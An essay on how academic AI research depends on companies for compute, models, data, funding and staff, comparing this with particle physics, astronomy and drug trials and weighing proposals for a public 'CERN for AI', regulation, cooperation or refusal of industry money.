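# Academic AI's Dependence on Industry Compared with Physics, Astronomy and Drug Research

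## What academic AI researchers depend on companies for

Universities once built the most important artificial intelligence (AI) systems, but companies now build them. A frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, almost always comes from a firm such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A university researcher who wants to know how it works or where it fails needs something from that firm or one of its rivals, whether computing power (compute), the model itself, data, a grant, or a job for a graduating student. The same firms sell the models, so they stand to gain or lose from what the research finds.

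Scientists in other fields have been in a similar position for decades. Particle physicists and astronomers use machines that few universities could buy, and medical researchers test drugs with money from the companies that make them. These fields are useful comparisons for AI because each lost some, but not all, of its independence.

### How industry took the lead

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. The share of new AI PhDs who went to work in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to nearly 70% in 2020. *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, a Brookings follow-up to the article, reports that life-science companies hired between 30% and 40% of new PhDs in their field over the same years. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, the average company model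 in 2021 was 29 times the size of the average academic one.

Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was behind all this. It works better with more data and compute, and companies with many customers and large data centres already had both. Drug research has expensive stages too, but the work divides fairly naturally between universities, which can look for new drug targets at reasonable cost, and companies, which can run most of the clinical trials. Thompson told Eastwood, in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, that AI work cannot be divided in this way. A new version of ChatGPT has to build on the whole existing model, so an academic who wants to improve it cannot work on just an affordable part.

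### What companies supply

The shortage of compute is the easiest to measure. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that in a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, the typical respondent could use about four graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more over the internet. The compute that goes into notable models has been doubling about every five months. Rich universities have more compute than other universities, but far less than large companies. Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, point out that Princeton announced the purchase of 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips in the same week that Meta announced 350,000. Public computing centres fill part of the gap. Academics who need more have to rent it, and the big providers (Amazon, Google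 and Microsoft) either develop leading models themselves or have partnerships with firms that do. These providers can raise their prices, and they can give free credits to projects they like and then let the credits lapse.

Academic researchers also depend on companies for models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, identified 95 models released in 2025 that it judged notable, which is not a complete count of that year's models. Industry made 87 of them and academia made one, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Developers gave access to 45 of the 95 through an API, an interface that sends a user's questions to the company's servers and returns the answers, so the user never has a copy of the model. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95.

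Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that the finished model consists of. Researchers who download the weights can keep them, even if the company doesn't publish those of its next model. Access through an API is less secure, because the company can retire or change the model halfway through a study, cap the number of questions or close the account, which can make the experiment impossible to repeat. The company also decides which outsiders get free or early access, and the rest have to wait. Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier note in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026) that researchers inside OpenAI use models months before the public can.

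Academic researchers depend on companies for access to training data. Without it, they cannot rule out that a model was trained on the test questions, so a high score may reflect little more than memorization. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose even the size of the training set for several of their largest recent models. Researchers also want records of how people use these systems, which only the operator of a service has. A company can refuse to share them, often for a good reason such as its users' privacy. If it shares only a selection, researchers cannot check what it left out.

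Academic researchers depend less on companies for money, because governments still pay for most academic work. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that among papers on large AI models that name a funder, 85.5% had government money and 29.3% had company money, with some overlap. But public money is getting harder to win. Allen and Taufer report that the US National Science Foundation funded 26% of proposals before fiscal year 2025 and 19% that year. The recent growth in computing research budgets has also gone mostly to departments that were already well funded. This makes company grants more attractive, though a company can choose the project, ask to see drafts or decline to renew. Such grants are ordinary. Brookings discloses that the MIT project behind the *Science* article takes money from Microsoft, IBM and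 Accenture, alongside public and charitable funds, though the project still published a warning about industry's influence.

The share of new AI PhDs going into industry has fallen a little since Ahmed and colleagues wrote. Of those in the United States and Canada who took jobs in industry, academia or government in 2024, 65% went to industry, down from a peak of 77% in 2022. Stanford HAI describes the industry share as flat in its summary, but its chart shows that the number of industry hires was flat (280 in 2022, 288 in 2024) while academic hires rose from 79 to 145. Pay still strongly favours industry. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago summarises a study that followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States over two decades. The top 1% in industry came to earn $1.94 million a year, against $392,000 for the top 1% in academia, both in 2015 dollars. Researchers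 who left universities permanently went on to write 65% fewer papers a year.

An employer can openly attach conditions to a job, including a right to approve papers. Its influence on people who are still at a university is harder to measure. A doctoral student who plans to apply to a company in two years has a reason not to embarrass it now, and so does a professor with a second job there. The same study found that AI academics have been drawing a growing share of their income from second jobs since about 2017. It seems plausible that these ties make academics more cautious, but salary and hiring data cannot show how often that happens.

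### The compute divide and what followed

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined what academics do when they cannot afford experiments, using about 1.2 million papers published between 2012 and 2021 in the 25 largest sub-fields of machine learning. It used the frequency of words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts as a rough measure of how much compute a topic demanded. Where these words became 10% more common, the share of papers by purely academic teams fell by 1.73%, and by 2.76% in language modelling. In a separate set of 650 notable models, academic labs made about 65% of those in the top quarter for compute in the early 2010s, but about 10% in the early 2020s.

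Some of that retreat may reflect how the work is counted. When a professor takes on a co-author from Google, their joint work no longer counts as "academic-only", even though the professor is still working on the topic. Collaborations of this kind account for about a fifth of the large models since 2012. The fall in models that academics built on their own is harder to explain this way. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that came out in 2022, one came from academic institutions alone.

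Besiroglu and colleagues also saw academics turning to models that companies had released. Their example is BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. The number of papers studying BERT or its close relatives at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021. They worried that this would leave influential models with less scrutiny. Academics can criticise a technology independently of the firms that have invested in it, and they are more open about their methods. In a small sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models, all-company teams were about 32 percentage points less likely to release their code than all-academic teams.

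Building on company models has since become the normal way to work. Hao and colleagues studied papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular uses, at eight leading conferences. These made up 2% of accepted papers in 2022 and 35% in 2024, and about three in four had a senior author from academia. The authors of these papers most often used Meta's Llama, whose weights are public, and after it OpenAI's GPT models, whose weights mostly are not. The median paper used four GPUs. Only 13% of the papers dealt with pretraining, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of general data, while almost half dealt with running a finished model. (The GPU figures are shaky. About one paper in six gave a number, and nearly half of the authors whose own count could be compared with their paper's had used more chips than the paper reported.)

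Academics have lost ground in building large models, but they still study them. By Stanford HAI's count, academia produced 68% of AI publications in 2024, and industry's contribution to the year's 100 most-cited publications fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. One explanation is that researchers with a good idea and a few GPUs may still be able to do influential work. There is some support for this. Hao and colleagues found only a modest link between the number of GPUs and citations, although the link with total processing power was stronger. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title for papers on language processing. Another explanation is that companies have stopped publishing their best work. This is probably at least part of the reason, since they have also stopped disclosing basic facts about their largest models.

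### Four questions that define independence

Counting papers and chips does not settle how free the researchers are. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, rest the authority of universities on their capacity to produce and validate knowledge independently of political or commercial power. That is a reasonable ideal but too general to check against a particular study. A narrower definition is easier to apply. Researchers are independent to the extent that they can choose a question, use the instrument, see the data and publish the result without needing leave from a party that has a stake in the answer. For any piece of research one can then ask:

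- Who chooses the research question?
- Who controls the instrument? In AI this can be the model under study or the compute that runs it.
- Who holds the data?
- Who can stop publication?

The answers often differ within a single project. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, an academic at MIT, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, showed that commercial face-recognition systems had racial and gender biases. They chose the question, assembled their own test photographs and published. But the companies controlled the systems and held the training data, so the two could demonstrate the errors from outside and had little means of tracing the cause. Gebru later moved to Google and co-wrote a critical paper on large language models, which reportedly cost her the job, an episode that Besiroglu and colleagues cite as a reason to want such work done by academics, preferably with tenure. (Google described her departure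 as a resignation.)

University rules on academic freedom mostly protect researchers' right to choose their questions and publish their results, but don't give them access to companies' models or datasets. This is why, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) observes, academics can be formally free and still unable to investigate the systems that matter most.

### Costly facilities and interested owners

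Researchers may depend on somebody else's equipment because it costs too much for a university to own, or because its owner has a stake in how the research turns out. A biologist who rents chips from Google to study bird migration has the first kind of dependence. The second kind affects a computer scientist who needs Google's permission to test whether its Gemini model gives dangerous advice, even if Google behaves impeccably.

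A shortage of computing power and a company's control over access to its models call for different remedies. Public computing centres usually turn down proposals because they have too few machines, and more money would buy more. A centre loses nothing if a study finds that a model misleads its users, but the model's developer might lose customers, and no research grant obliges the developer to allow the study. Scarcity limits how many questions researchers can ask, while a developer can also influence which answers come out by refusing studies whose findings it expects to dislike.

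Public funders have preferences too. Allen and Taufer worry that academics will drift towards national priorities such as AI and quantum computing because that is where the grants are. A government that has tied its prestige to its AI industry may also have some stake in the findings. Still, it is a milder problem for a funder to steer researchers towards a topic than to have revenue at risk from the results.

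The distinction matters for the comparison because people who want to help academic AI often look to physics as a model. Ahmed suggested to Eastwood an international effort similar to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and Klyman and colleagues cite both CERN and Fermilab, its American counterpart, as models. CERN addresses the problem of cost. It is less clear whether its example also helps with the problem of interested owners, so the comparison needs astronomy and drug research as well.

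In particle physics, governments pay for the accelerators, and no company's sales depend on measurements such as a particle's mass. University physicists use the accelerators through collaborations, often of thousands of scientists, that build a detector, run it and publish the results jointly.

Astronomers use telescopes owned by public observatories or by private groups of universities and donors. On most large telescopes, a panel of scientists called a time allocation committee ranks the proposals, but a private owner can reserve nights for its own members.

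In drug research, the owner usually has a stake in the result. The company that hopes to sell a drug often sponsors its trials, meaning that it starts them, pays for them or takes legal responsibility for them. It also commonly holds the data.

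## Four views on how academics should respond

Academics who want more independence from AI companies disagree about how to get it. Some want governments to build a public laboratory where university researchers could train frontier models. Others would leave the models with the companies and have the law determine what the companies must disclose and whom they must give access to. Some would rather negotiate with the companies and concentrate on what universities do well. A few think academics should refuse company money, as well as any access that the company still controls.

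Many people hold more than one of these views, but the views compete for money and political attention, and they rest on different ideas about what has gone wrong. A public laboratory mainly addresses the cost of research, regulation addresses secrecy, and refusal addresses the influence of money. People who favour cooperation tend to think these problems are less serious than supporters of the other views do.

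### Build a public laboratory

In 2024 Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, called on governments to do for AI what they had done for particle physics. He wants an "AI telescope", the largest data and computing centre on Earth, where academics could train the most powerful models and study them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What intelligence is, and how to make AI safe, are difficult questions of a kind that society has long given to universities.
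2. Academics cannot answer them by working only on small models, or by adapting models that somebody else has trained.
3. No university has enough computing power to train the largest models.
4. Governments have paid for scientific instruments that cost billions before, including CERN's Large Hadron Collider and the James Webb Space Telescope.
5. Governments should therefore pay for an instrument of this kind for AI.

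The second premise is the easiest to dispute, since academics already publish a great deal about models that companies trained. Baldi considers such work to be on the fringes of the subject. He thinks AI is something to discover as well as build. People learned from telescopes that they were not at the centre of the universe, and he expects them to learn the same about intelligence from computers. He also compares the science of AI with fluid dynamics, which engineers have to understand before they can build a safe aircraft. If he is right, leaving the largest models to companies is a bit like leaving the largest telescopes to them.

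Hundreds of permanent staff would run the centre, and thousands of academic laboratories would use it through large collaborations like those in physics and astronomy. Baldi rejects the cheaper idea of computing centres shared by a few elite universities because he thinks they would be far too small and would leave out most of the talent in academia. He would like the project to be international and expects it to cost more than $100 billion over time.

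Baldi admits that his telescope, unlike real ones, would compete directly with companies. He therefore suggests winning their support and sharing hardware, data and training with them. He also says that selling access to the resulting models might help pay for the research. Both suggestions could bring back the problem that the laboratory is meant to solve. If it got its data from Google, it would need Google's goodwill, and if it relied partly on income from a model, its managers would have their own reason to dislike a study that found the model unsafe.

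Hoos and Irgens, chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, also want a "CERN for AI", but their aim is to restore Europe's technological sovereignty. In a viewpoint summarised in CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), they compare the present with the years after the Second World War, when Europe's best physicists were leaving for the United States. Twelve countries responded by founding CERN. Europe now depends on AI from a few American companies, which also employ many European scientists, and Hoos and Irgens think the same response would work again.

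Hoos and Irgens are strict about what counts as a "CERN for AI". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of one. But they point out that her Commission has since offered a series of supercomputers and a bundle of research grants, which in their view have little in common with CERN. They want a treaty between governments that would protect the laboratory's budget for decades. The laboratory would take only public money, and no company, country or EU institution would control it. Scientists would come to a single site from all over Europe and later return to their own universities.

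Of the proposals for a public laboratory, this one does the most to keep out owners with a stake in the results. But sovereignty and independent research could still conflict. Governments that had paid for a European rival to ChatGPT might not welcome a finding by their own laboratory that the American product was safer.

In *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues make trustworthy AI the laboratory's core mission. They say that nobody yet knows how to make frontier models safe and reliable, and that Europe cannot count on profit-driven foreign companies to find out, or on regulation alone. This is close to Baldi's argument about safety. But they also want the laboratory to improve Europe's economy and security, support start-ups and build its own frontier models. They would accept private co-funding after "rigorous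 screening" and keep some of the work secret where security required it.

The Centre for Future Generations also prefers a different legal form. Its later blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*, recommends a Joint Undertaking, a type of public partnership that already exists in EU law, under the ultimate control of the member countries. This would probably be quicker to set up than a treaty organisation. It would also operate within the EU's institutional framework, whereas Hoos and Irgens want a laboratory that the Commission does not control.

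The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, uses the same label for something much bigger. He would gradually merge the efforts of many companies and countries into one civilian project, far enough ahead of everybody else that it could slow down whenever safety required. The partners would begin by making their chips and data centres very hard to steal from, and might try dividing up technical secrets so that no single leaker could reveal them all. Brundage also wants the project to be transparent and to protect whistleblowers. But its purpose is safety, and an academic who wanted to publish details of its models would probably face more restrictions than at a university.

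A "CERN for AI" can mean an instrument for academics, a European competitor to OpenAI, or a merger of the leading developers. Academics' freedom to do research is the central aim only in Baldi's version. Under the other two, academics would have to ask a new owner for access. That owner might well be more generous than a company, but this would depend on rules nobody has written yet.

The European version has the most political momentum. In October 2026 a coalition of scientists and entrepreneurs published an open letter to EU leaders, The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026). One of its five priorities is "flagship institutions" for European talent, and the signatories want the money to come from the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments are now negotiating. Their main worry is that Europe is falling behind its global rivals.

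### Regulate the companies

Some people would rather regulate companies than build a public laboratory, because the laboratory would not reveal what companies have found out about their own products. For example, an academic who built a social network from scratch would still not know what Instagram does to teenagers, because Meta has the records. Governments already regulate drug companies in this way by making them register their trials.

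Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, make the most detailed case. They write about social media and search engines as well as AI, and take most of their examples from social media. They start from the fact that technology companies hold the data that would reveal any harm and also stand to lose if regulators act on it. A company in this position can influence the science in several ways:

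- It can keep unwelcome internal research secret, since its scientists usually need permission to publish.
- It can publish the studies that make its product look good, all of which may be accurate.
- It can choose study designs that are unlikely to detect harm. For instance, an experiment in which people give up a social network for a few weeks may miss damage that built up over years.
- It can fund academics whose methods or topics already suit it and leave them alone to do their work. Philosophers of science call this industrial selection.
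- It can restrict the data that everybody else needs.

This can happen even when the academics involved are completely honest, so rules against scientific misconduct do little to stop it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that both journals and governments need new rules.

Journals could act first. They often publish companies' experiments on users without the independent ethics approval they require from academics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues would end this exemption. If companies also had to register their studies, outsiders could see how many they started and never published. Authors, reviewers and editors would have to declare past grants from a company, collaborations with it and special access to its data, as well as payments and shares. Journals could retract a paper if its author hid such a tie. Editors would also ask whether the company had seen the results before it decided to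 go ahead with the study. They would no longer assume that a huge experiment that only a company can run is better evidence than a smaller independent study.

Other proposals need legislation. Companies would have to share data with researchers, which the EU's Digital Services Act has started to require of online platforms. Sensitive records could stay in "clean rooms", physical or virtual, where researchers can analyse the data but cannot take copies away, as they already do with US census records. A board with no ties to the company would decide who gets access. Companies would also have to release their internal research after some years, or at least say what experiments they had run. Governments would pay for more independent research and create an expert panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which could assess the evidence and press companies for data. More public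 money would help but would not close the gap with industry. Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, while US federal grants for research on misinformation came to $267 million over four years.

The duty to release internal research could backfire, because a company that has to publish whatever it finds may decide not to do the research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues raise this worry, which is why they suggest the weaker rule about listing experiments. They also oppose a complete separation of companies and universities, because collaborations give academics data they could not get otherwise and help their findings reach real products.

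These rules would need some adapting for frontier models. When researchers test whether a model will help somebody make a weapon, there may be no human subjects, so an ethics board would have nothing to approve. The researchers also need the model more than records of its users. But the principle behind the clean rooms carries over quite well. A law could oblige developers to admit qualified researchers, and an independent board could choose them. The company would still own the model but would no longer decide which researchers used it or what they published.

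Some advocates of regulation think governments need an international inspectorate more than a CERN for AI. Their model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites. They argue that the world lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. A new public laboratory would probably be well behind the leading companies, and good safety research does not help much if those companies are free to ignore it. A CERN that absorbed all the leading companies could make a real difference to safety, but they are unlikely to agree to merge. A more realistic plan is for governments to agree on limits that no developer may cross, and then set up a body that can check compliance.

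The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that inspectors would know what to check. If nobody can yet tell reliably whether a model is safe, somebody still has to do the science that inspectors would need. Inspection also has limits. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage says that such a body would need to know where the biggest data centres are and be able to inspect them, and that even this would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI.

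Governments could build both an inspection agency and a shared laboratory. In a proposal published by the Future of Life Institute (2024), an international agency would monitor large concentrations of computing power, and a CERN for AI would train frontier models in a single facility and share them under the agency's supervision. Only countries that accepted the agency's checks could import large numbers of chips. Inspection has recently had more support from heads of government. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

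Still, an inspectorate might do fairly little for academics. Inspectors would investigate what governments asked them to, and might have to keep much of it confidential. A psychologist studying whether chatbots make teenagers lonelier would learn nothing from a count of chips in a data centre. She would benefit only if the inspectorate published its findings or the same law gave university researchers a right of access.

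### Work with the companies

One view is that AI may be just another technology that has become too expensive for universities to build, like large ships, airliners or nuclear plants, and that academics should get on with the many things they can still do. Baldi rejects this argument but concedes that it has some wisdom. A professor of aeronautics can study turbulence for a whole career without owning an aircraft factory, and few people worry that this makes the field less independent.

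Neil Thompson, one of the researchers who documented the size of industry's lead in AI research, does not think this lead is bad in itself. "Industry being able to do AI research better isn't something to vilify," he told Eastwood, because it means cheaper and better products. In an interview with MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), he said the profit motive often pushes companies in the same direction as society, though not always.

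These remarks can support a case for cooperation. Companies will keep making frontier models whatever academics do, and many people will benefit from them. In most research that uses these models, the company has no reason to care about the results. Academics also have some bargaining power, because companies want to hire their students and gain credibility from working with them. On this view, it makes sense to negotiate for access and save scarce public money for work that companies neglect, rather than waste it on a second-best copy of what OpenAI already has.

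In *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), four leaders of Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describe what that neglected work might be. They report that Google DeepMind now holds back some papers for six months and reviews them more strictly, and that Meta has made deep cuts to its fundamental research group. Universities can do the open science that companies are giving up. In the 1980s, researchers openly published the back-propagation algorithm, the basis for training neural networks, and shared datasets such as ImageNet later gave the whole field a common test. Universities can also train students and bring in social scientists and ethicists.

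The Stanford article proposes doing this in a network that includes companies, governments and non-profits. It also says that universities lack the computing power, data and software engineers to train students for work on large models, and it proposes research centres on several continents that would share these resources. Although the article begins by arguing for specialising, its proposal is close to the case for public laboratories.

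The European Commission is trying something closer to pure cooperation. According to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026), the Commission launched the RAISE scheme in October 2026, under which companies and foundations give researchers access to models, computing capacity, data or training. The first contributors include Google DeepMind, Nvidia and the French developer Mistral. They must pledge lasting support for science that goes beyond their direct commercial interests. The scheme looks useful for a chemist who wants to use a model to search for new materials, but its value to a researcher who wants to test whether Gemini deceives its users depends on whether Google can withdraw its contribution.

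This difference also weakens the comparison with aircraft. Anybody can study how air flows over a wing, but much of the science of AI concerns particular models that companies own.

It is also hard to find a speciality that companies will leave alone. Brookings points out that basic and applied work overlap in AI, so companies are unlikely to leave basic research to academics. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design on which ChatGPT is based, as basic research in 2017, and companies put it into their models almost immediately. Academics could instead specialise in checking company models, which companies have the least reason to do well themselves, but this is also the work for which companies have the most reason to refuse access. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a collaboration in which Meta had to approve all the experimental designs. The collaboration's own independent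 observer called it "independence by permission".

Thompson would probably not accept the whole case. His remark supports the premise that industry's lead does some good, but it does not show that academics can manage without a large laboratory of their own. He and his co-author Nur Ahmed want academics to have enough resources to do AI research in the public interest. He told Eastwood that one way to check a company's model for fairness is to build a different model and compare the two, which takes money.

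### Refuse money and access on the companies' terms

People who favour refusal think that companies gained their influence through years of friendly negotiation. Two works from the early 2020s set out most of the argument.

In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Meredith Whittaker, now at the Signal Foundation, argues that the celebrated progress in AI during the 2010s came mainly from concentrated data and computing power, and much less from new scientific ideas. A few companies owned both resources, so universities that wanted to take part had to depend on them. This gave the companies influence over what the public knows about AI and the business behind it. Whittaker compares their position with that of the US military during the Cold War, which in her account shaped what academics studied and punished dissenters.

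Whittaker says companies also gain this influence by funding and promoting their weakest critics, often institutions and coalitions concerned with AI ethics. These critics treat the companies' power as an abstract question of governance and take the industry's present form for granted. The companies also promote technical fixes that present discrimination by AI as a matter of faulty code. In her view, this makes elite engineers the judges of bias and shuts out scholars who study power but have no training in computer science. She wants researchers to name these pressures openly, including their own compromises. This is less than a boycott, but researchers who describe their own funding as a form of capture would find it hard to feel comfortable applying for more.

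In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla reach a more direct conclusion by comparing technology companies with tobacco companies. In the 1950s, as evidence grew that smoking causes lung cancer, the tobacco industry set up a body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, to fund independent scientists. By 1986 it claimed to have spent over $130 million and produced nearly 2,600 papers. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that much of this was good science. But most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and some went to research on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping birds as pets. The industry's lawyers often chose the projects, and they would not fund anybody who acknowledged that nicotine is addictive. The industry could therefore distort a whole field without asking any scientist to change a result.

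Abdalla and Abdalla find the usual safeguards inadequate. Peer review did not protect medicine from tobacco money, and disclosure reveals a conflict of interest but does not remove it. They therefore endorse what the bioethicist Daniel Goldberg calls "sequestration", which means ending the financial relationship or at least severely reducing it. Google has used similar reasoning, dismissing a critical non-profit's findings because Oracle, a rival, had funded the group.

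To find out how common such ties are in AI, Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They identified 49 who had published on the ethics of AI, and could establish the research funding of 33 of them. Of these, 19 had received money directly from a large technology company. Including past jobs and support during graduate school raised the count to 32 of the 33 whose history was known. These numbers are striking for a small and elite group, but they show only that the ties exist, not what the researchers would have written without them.

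Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge the obvious limits of their comparison with tobacco. Court cases forced the tobacco companies to release documents that revealed their intentions, while nobody has comparable evidence about technology companies. Most people also think that technology has done more good than harm. Abdalla and Abdalla chose the comparison partly to provoke a "negative gut reaction", because colleagues who read early drafts could not see how funding might sway research. Readers' disgust at tobacco is not evidence about AI, though it may help persuade them.

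Refusal has a practical problem too. A researcher who turns down Google's terms may have no way to study Google's systems, and the work will fall to people who accept those terms. Abdalla and Abdalla answer that smart legislation could force companies to give access to academics with no ties to them, so this form of refusal depends on regulation.

A milder version is to refuse only where the company keeps control. For example, an academic could accept an unconditional grant but decline a contract that lets the company approve the paper. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who oppose a complete separation, give similar advice. They say that before joining a company project, academics should ask whether its restrictions will bias the design and whether the company can look at the results and then pull out. If either is true, they advise changing the terms or considering leaving.

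More recent work has mostly developed the diagnosis. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) apply what medicine has learned about conflicts of interest to FAccT, a leading conference on fairness in computing, and examine how far companies have captured it. For *A study of industry influence in the field of AI research*, Berman, Williams and Cohen (2024) interviewed 90 academics in university AI networks, one of whom said that so much money "has gravitational influence for universities". In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) also accuse governments of complicity with the industry. If they are right, academics cannot simply wait for regulators to make companies open up. Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier, who explained in 2026 why they had opted not to work at the AI labs, are a current example of refusal, though forgoing a company job is a different sacrifice from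 giving up grants or access to models.

Whittaker's comparison with the Cold War also poses a problem for supporters of a public laboratory, because the funder then was a government. If military money could shape what academics studied, public ownership may not be enough to make a laboratory independent, especially one that exists to win a technological race.

### What the disagreement depends on

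Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much a society should trust large companies. But a good part of it comes down to questions of fact:

- **Does independence require owning the facility?** Hoos and Irgens want scientists to have a laboratory that no company or single government controls. Supporters of regulation think an enforceable right to use somebody else's model would do.
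- **Does a funder with a stake in the results change them?** If it rarely does, academics who refuse company money are giving up a lot for little benefit. It also matters whether the funder changes the findings of individual studies or only the choice of topics, since different remedies would apply.
- **Do rules correct the problem?** The proposals of Bak-Coleman and colleagues borrow heavily from medicine, so they are more promising if similar rules have made drug research more trustworthy.
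- **Can outsiders already publish findings that embarrass the companies?** Cooperation is a reasonable policy if academics with negotiated access regularly do this and keep their access afterwards.
- **Can public money pay for a big enough laboratory?** If it can't, Baldi's telescope would always be pointing at models that companies had already left behind.

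## How particle physicists share accelerators they do not own

Nobody can study the Higgs boson directly without the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre underground ring near Geneva that smashes protons together. It belongs to CERN, and no university could afford to build another. Depending on somebody else's instrument does not by itself take away scientists' independence. If it did, particle physicists would be worse off than AI researchers, who can switch from one company's model to another's.

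University physicists decide most of what the Large Hadron Collider looks for, and they regularly publish results that disappoint CERN, its owner. They can do this partly because no company has a stake in the results, and partly because governments and physicists negotiated rules that limit what an accelerator's owner can do. In the United States, physicists had to fight for those rules.

### The rules in CERN's treaty

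Most of CERN's protection from any single government rests on a few articles of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which its members amended in 1971:

- Article II limits CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and work closely related to it. CERN may have nothing to do with military requirements, and it has to publish its results or make them generally available in some other way.
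- Article V puts a Council in charge. Each member state may send two delegates but has only one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority. The budget needs two-thirds of the states that vote, and a new programme, such as a large accelerator, needs two-thirds of all members.
- Article VI forbids the director-general and the staff to take instructions from any government or other outside authority. Governments promise in return not to try to influence them.
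- Article VII ties each state's contribution to its national income, averaged over three years. The Council revises the scale every three years and can cap what any one state pays.
- Article XII lets a state leave, but its membership runs until at least the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice.

Separating money from votes is probably the most important of these. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget but has one vote, the same as Estonia, so it cannot buy a decision, although the others will listen when it complains about costs. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, each country has two delegates, one representing its government and the other its scientists.

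CERN kept operating without Spain, which left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. A national laboratory is more vulnerable because a single parliament can close it.

The duty to publish has a limit. Under Article III, no state has to share information if it believes this would harm its security. That protects secrets a government already holds, but it gives no government a right to lock up what CERN discovers. (A treaty for a "CERN for AI" could copy most of these articles, though governments would probably find the ban on military work much harder to accept.)

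All this restrains governments. It does not entitle any particular physicist to use the machine.

### From a proposal to data

ATLAS, one of the two largest detectors at the LHC, shows how physicists gain access to an accelerator. In 1992, long before the LHC was built, three groups of physicists sent CERN letters of intent for big general-purpose detectors. A committee of scientists compared the proposals and recommended that two, ATLAS and CMS, proceed. It turned down the third, even though a Nobel laureate, Samuel Ting, led that group.

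ATLAS and CMS then wrote full technical proposals. The committee's referees questioned them about the physics, the engineering and the cost. CERN's management gave formal approval only after the committee was satisfied. Universities and national funding agencies signed agreements about who would build and pay for each part. The detectors recorded their first high-energy collisions in 2010, about 18 years after their letters of intent.

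CERN controls the accelerator, but it paid less than half the cost of each detector that records the collisions. The collaborations, which consist mostly of university groups, therefore control the detectors. A laboratory director who disliked a collaboration's result could not easily take its detector away.

The ATLAS detector runs whenever the LHC does, so members don't apply for time on the accelerator. Any member can propose an analysis of the data to the relevant working group. Storage is the scarce resource. Bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second, but the detector can keep only on the order of a thousand collisions a second. The collaboration chooses the rules for what to keep, and nobody can study the rest later, so physicists with an unusual idea have to argue for it before the data arrive.

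Smaller experiments, which use beams from CERN's older accelerators, compete for time. A team writes a proposal and presents it in an open session. Referees question the proposal, and a committee decides in private what to recommend. If CERN's research board approves, a coordinator gives the team some weeks of beam in the year's schedule. A team that is not ready when its weeks begin may have to wait a year for more.

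### How outside users won access in the United States

American physicists could not count on shared access to accelerators. In the early 1960s the best machines were at Berkeley in California and Brookhaven on Long Island, both managed by regional boards. According to CERN Courier, physicists from nearby universities directed the programmes at both sites, which were open mainly to them.

Leon Lederman of Columbia University, who later won a Nobel Prize, wrote the best-known complaint. As the Fermilab theorist Chris Quigg recounts in *In Leon's company, it seemed that anything might be possible* (2020), Lederman charged that strong in-house groups took the best beam time and left visiting physicists with what remained. In 1963 he proposed a "Truly National Laboratory" that would exist to serve visitors. Its own physicists would maintain the accelerator and could join experiments.

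These public laboratories had no product to sell, and their staff had no stake in what an outsider's experiment found. But the staff wanted to make the discoveries themselves. Public ownership did not change that, and a public AI laboratory with a talented permanent staff could easily develop the same problem.

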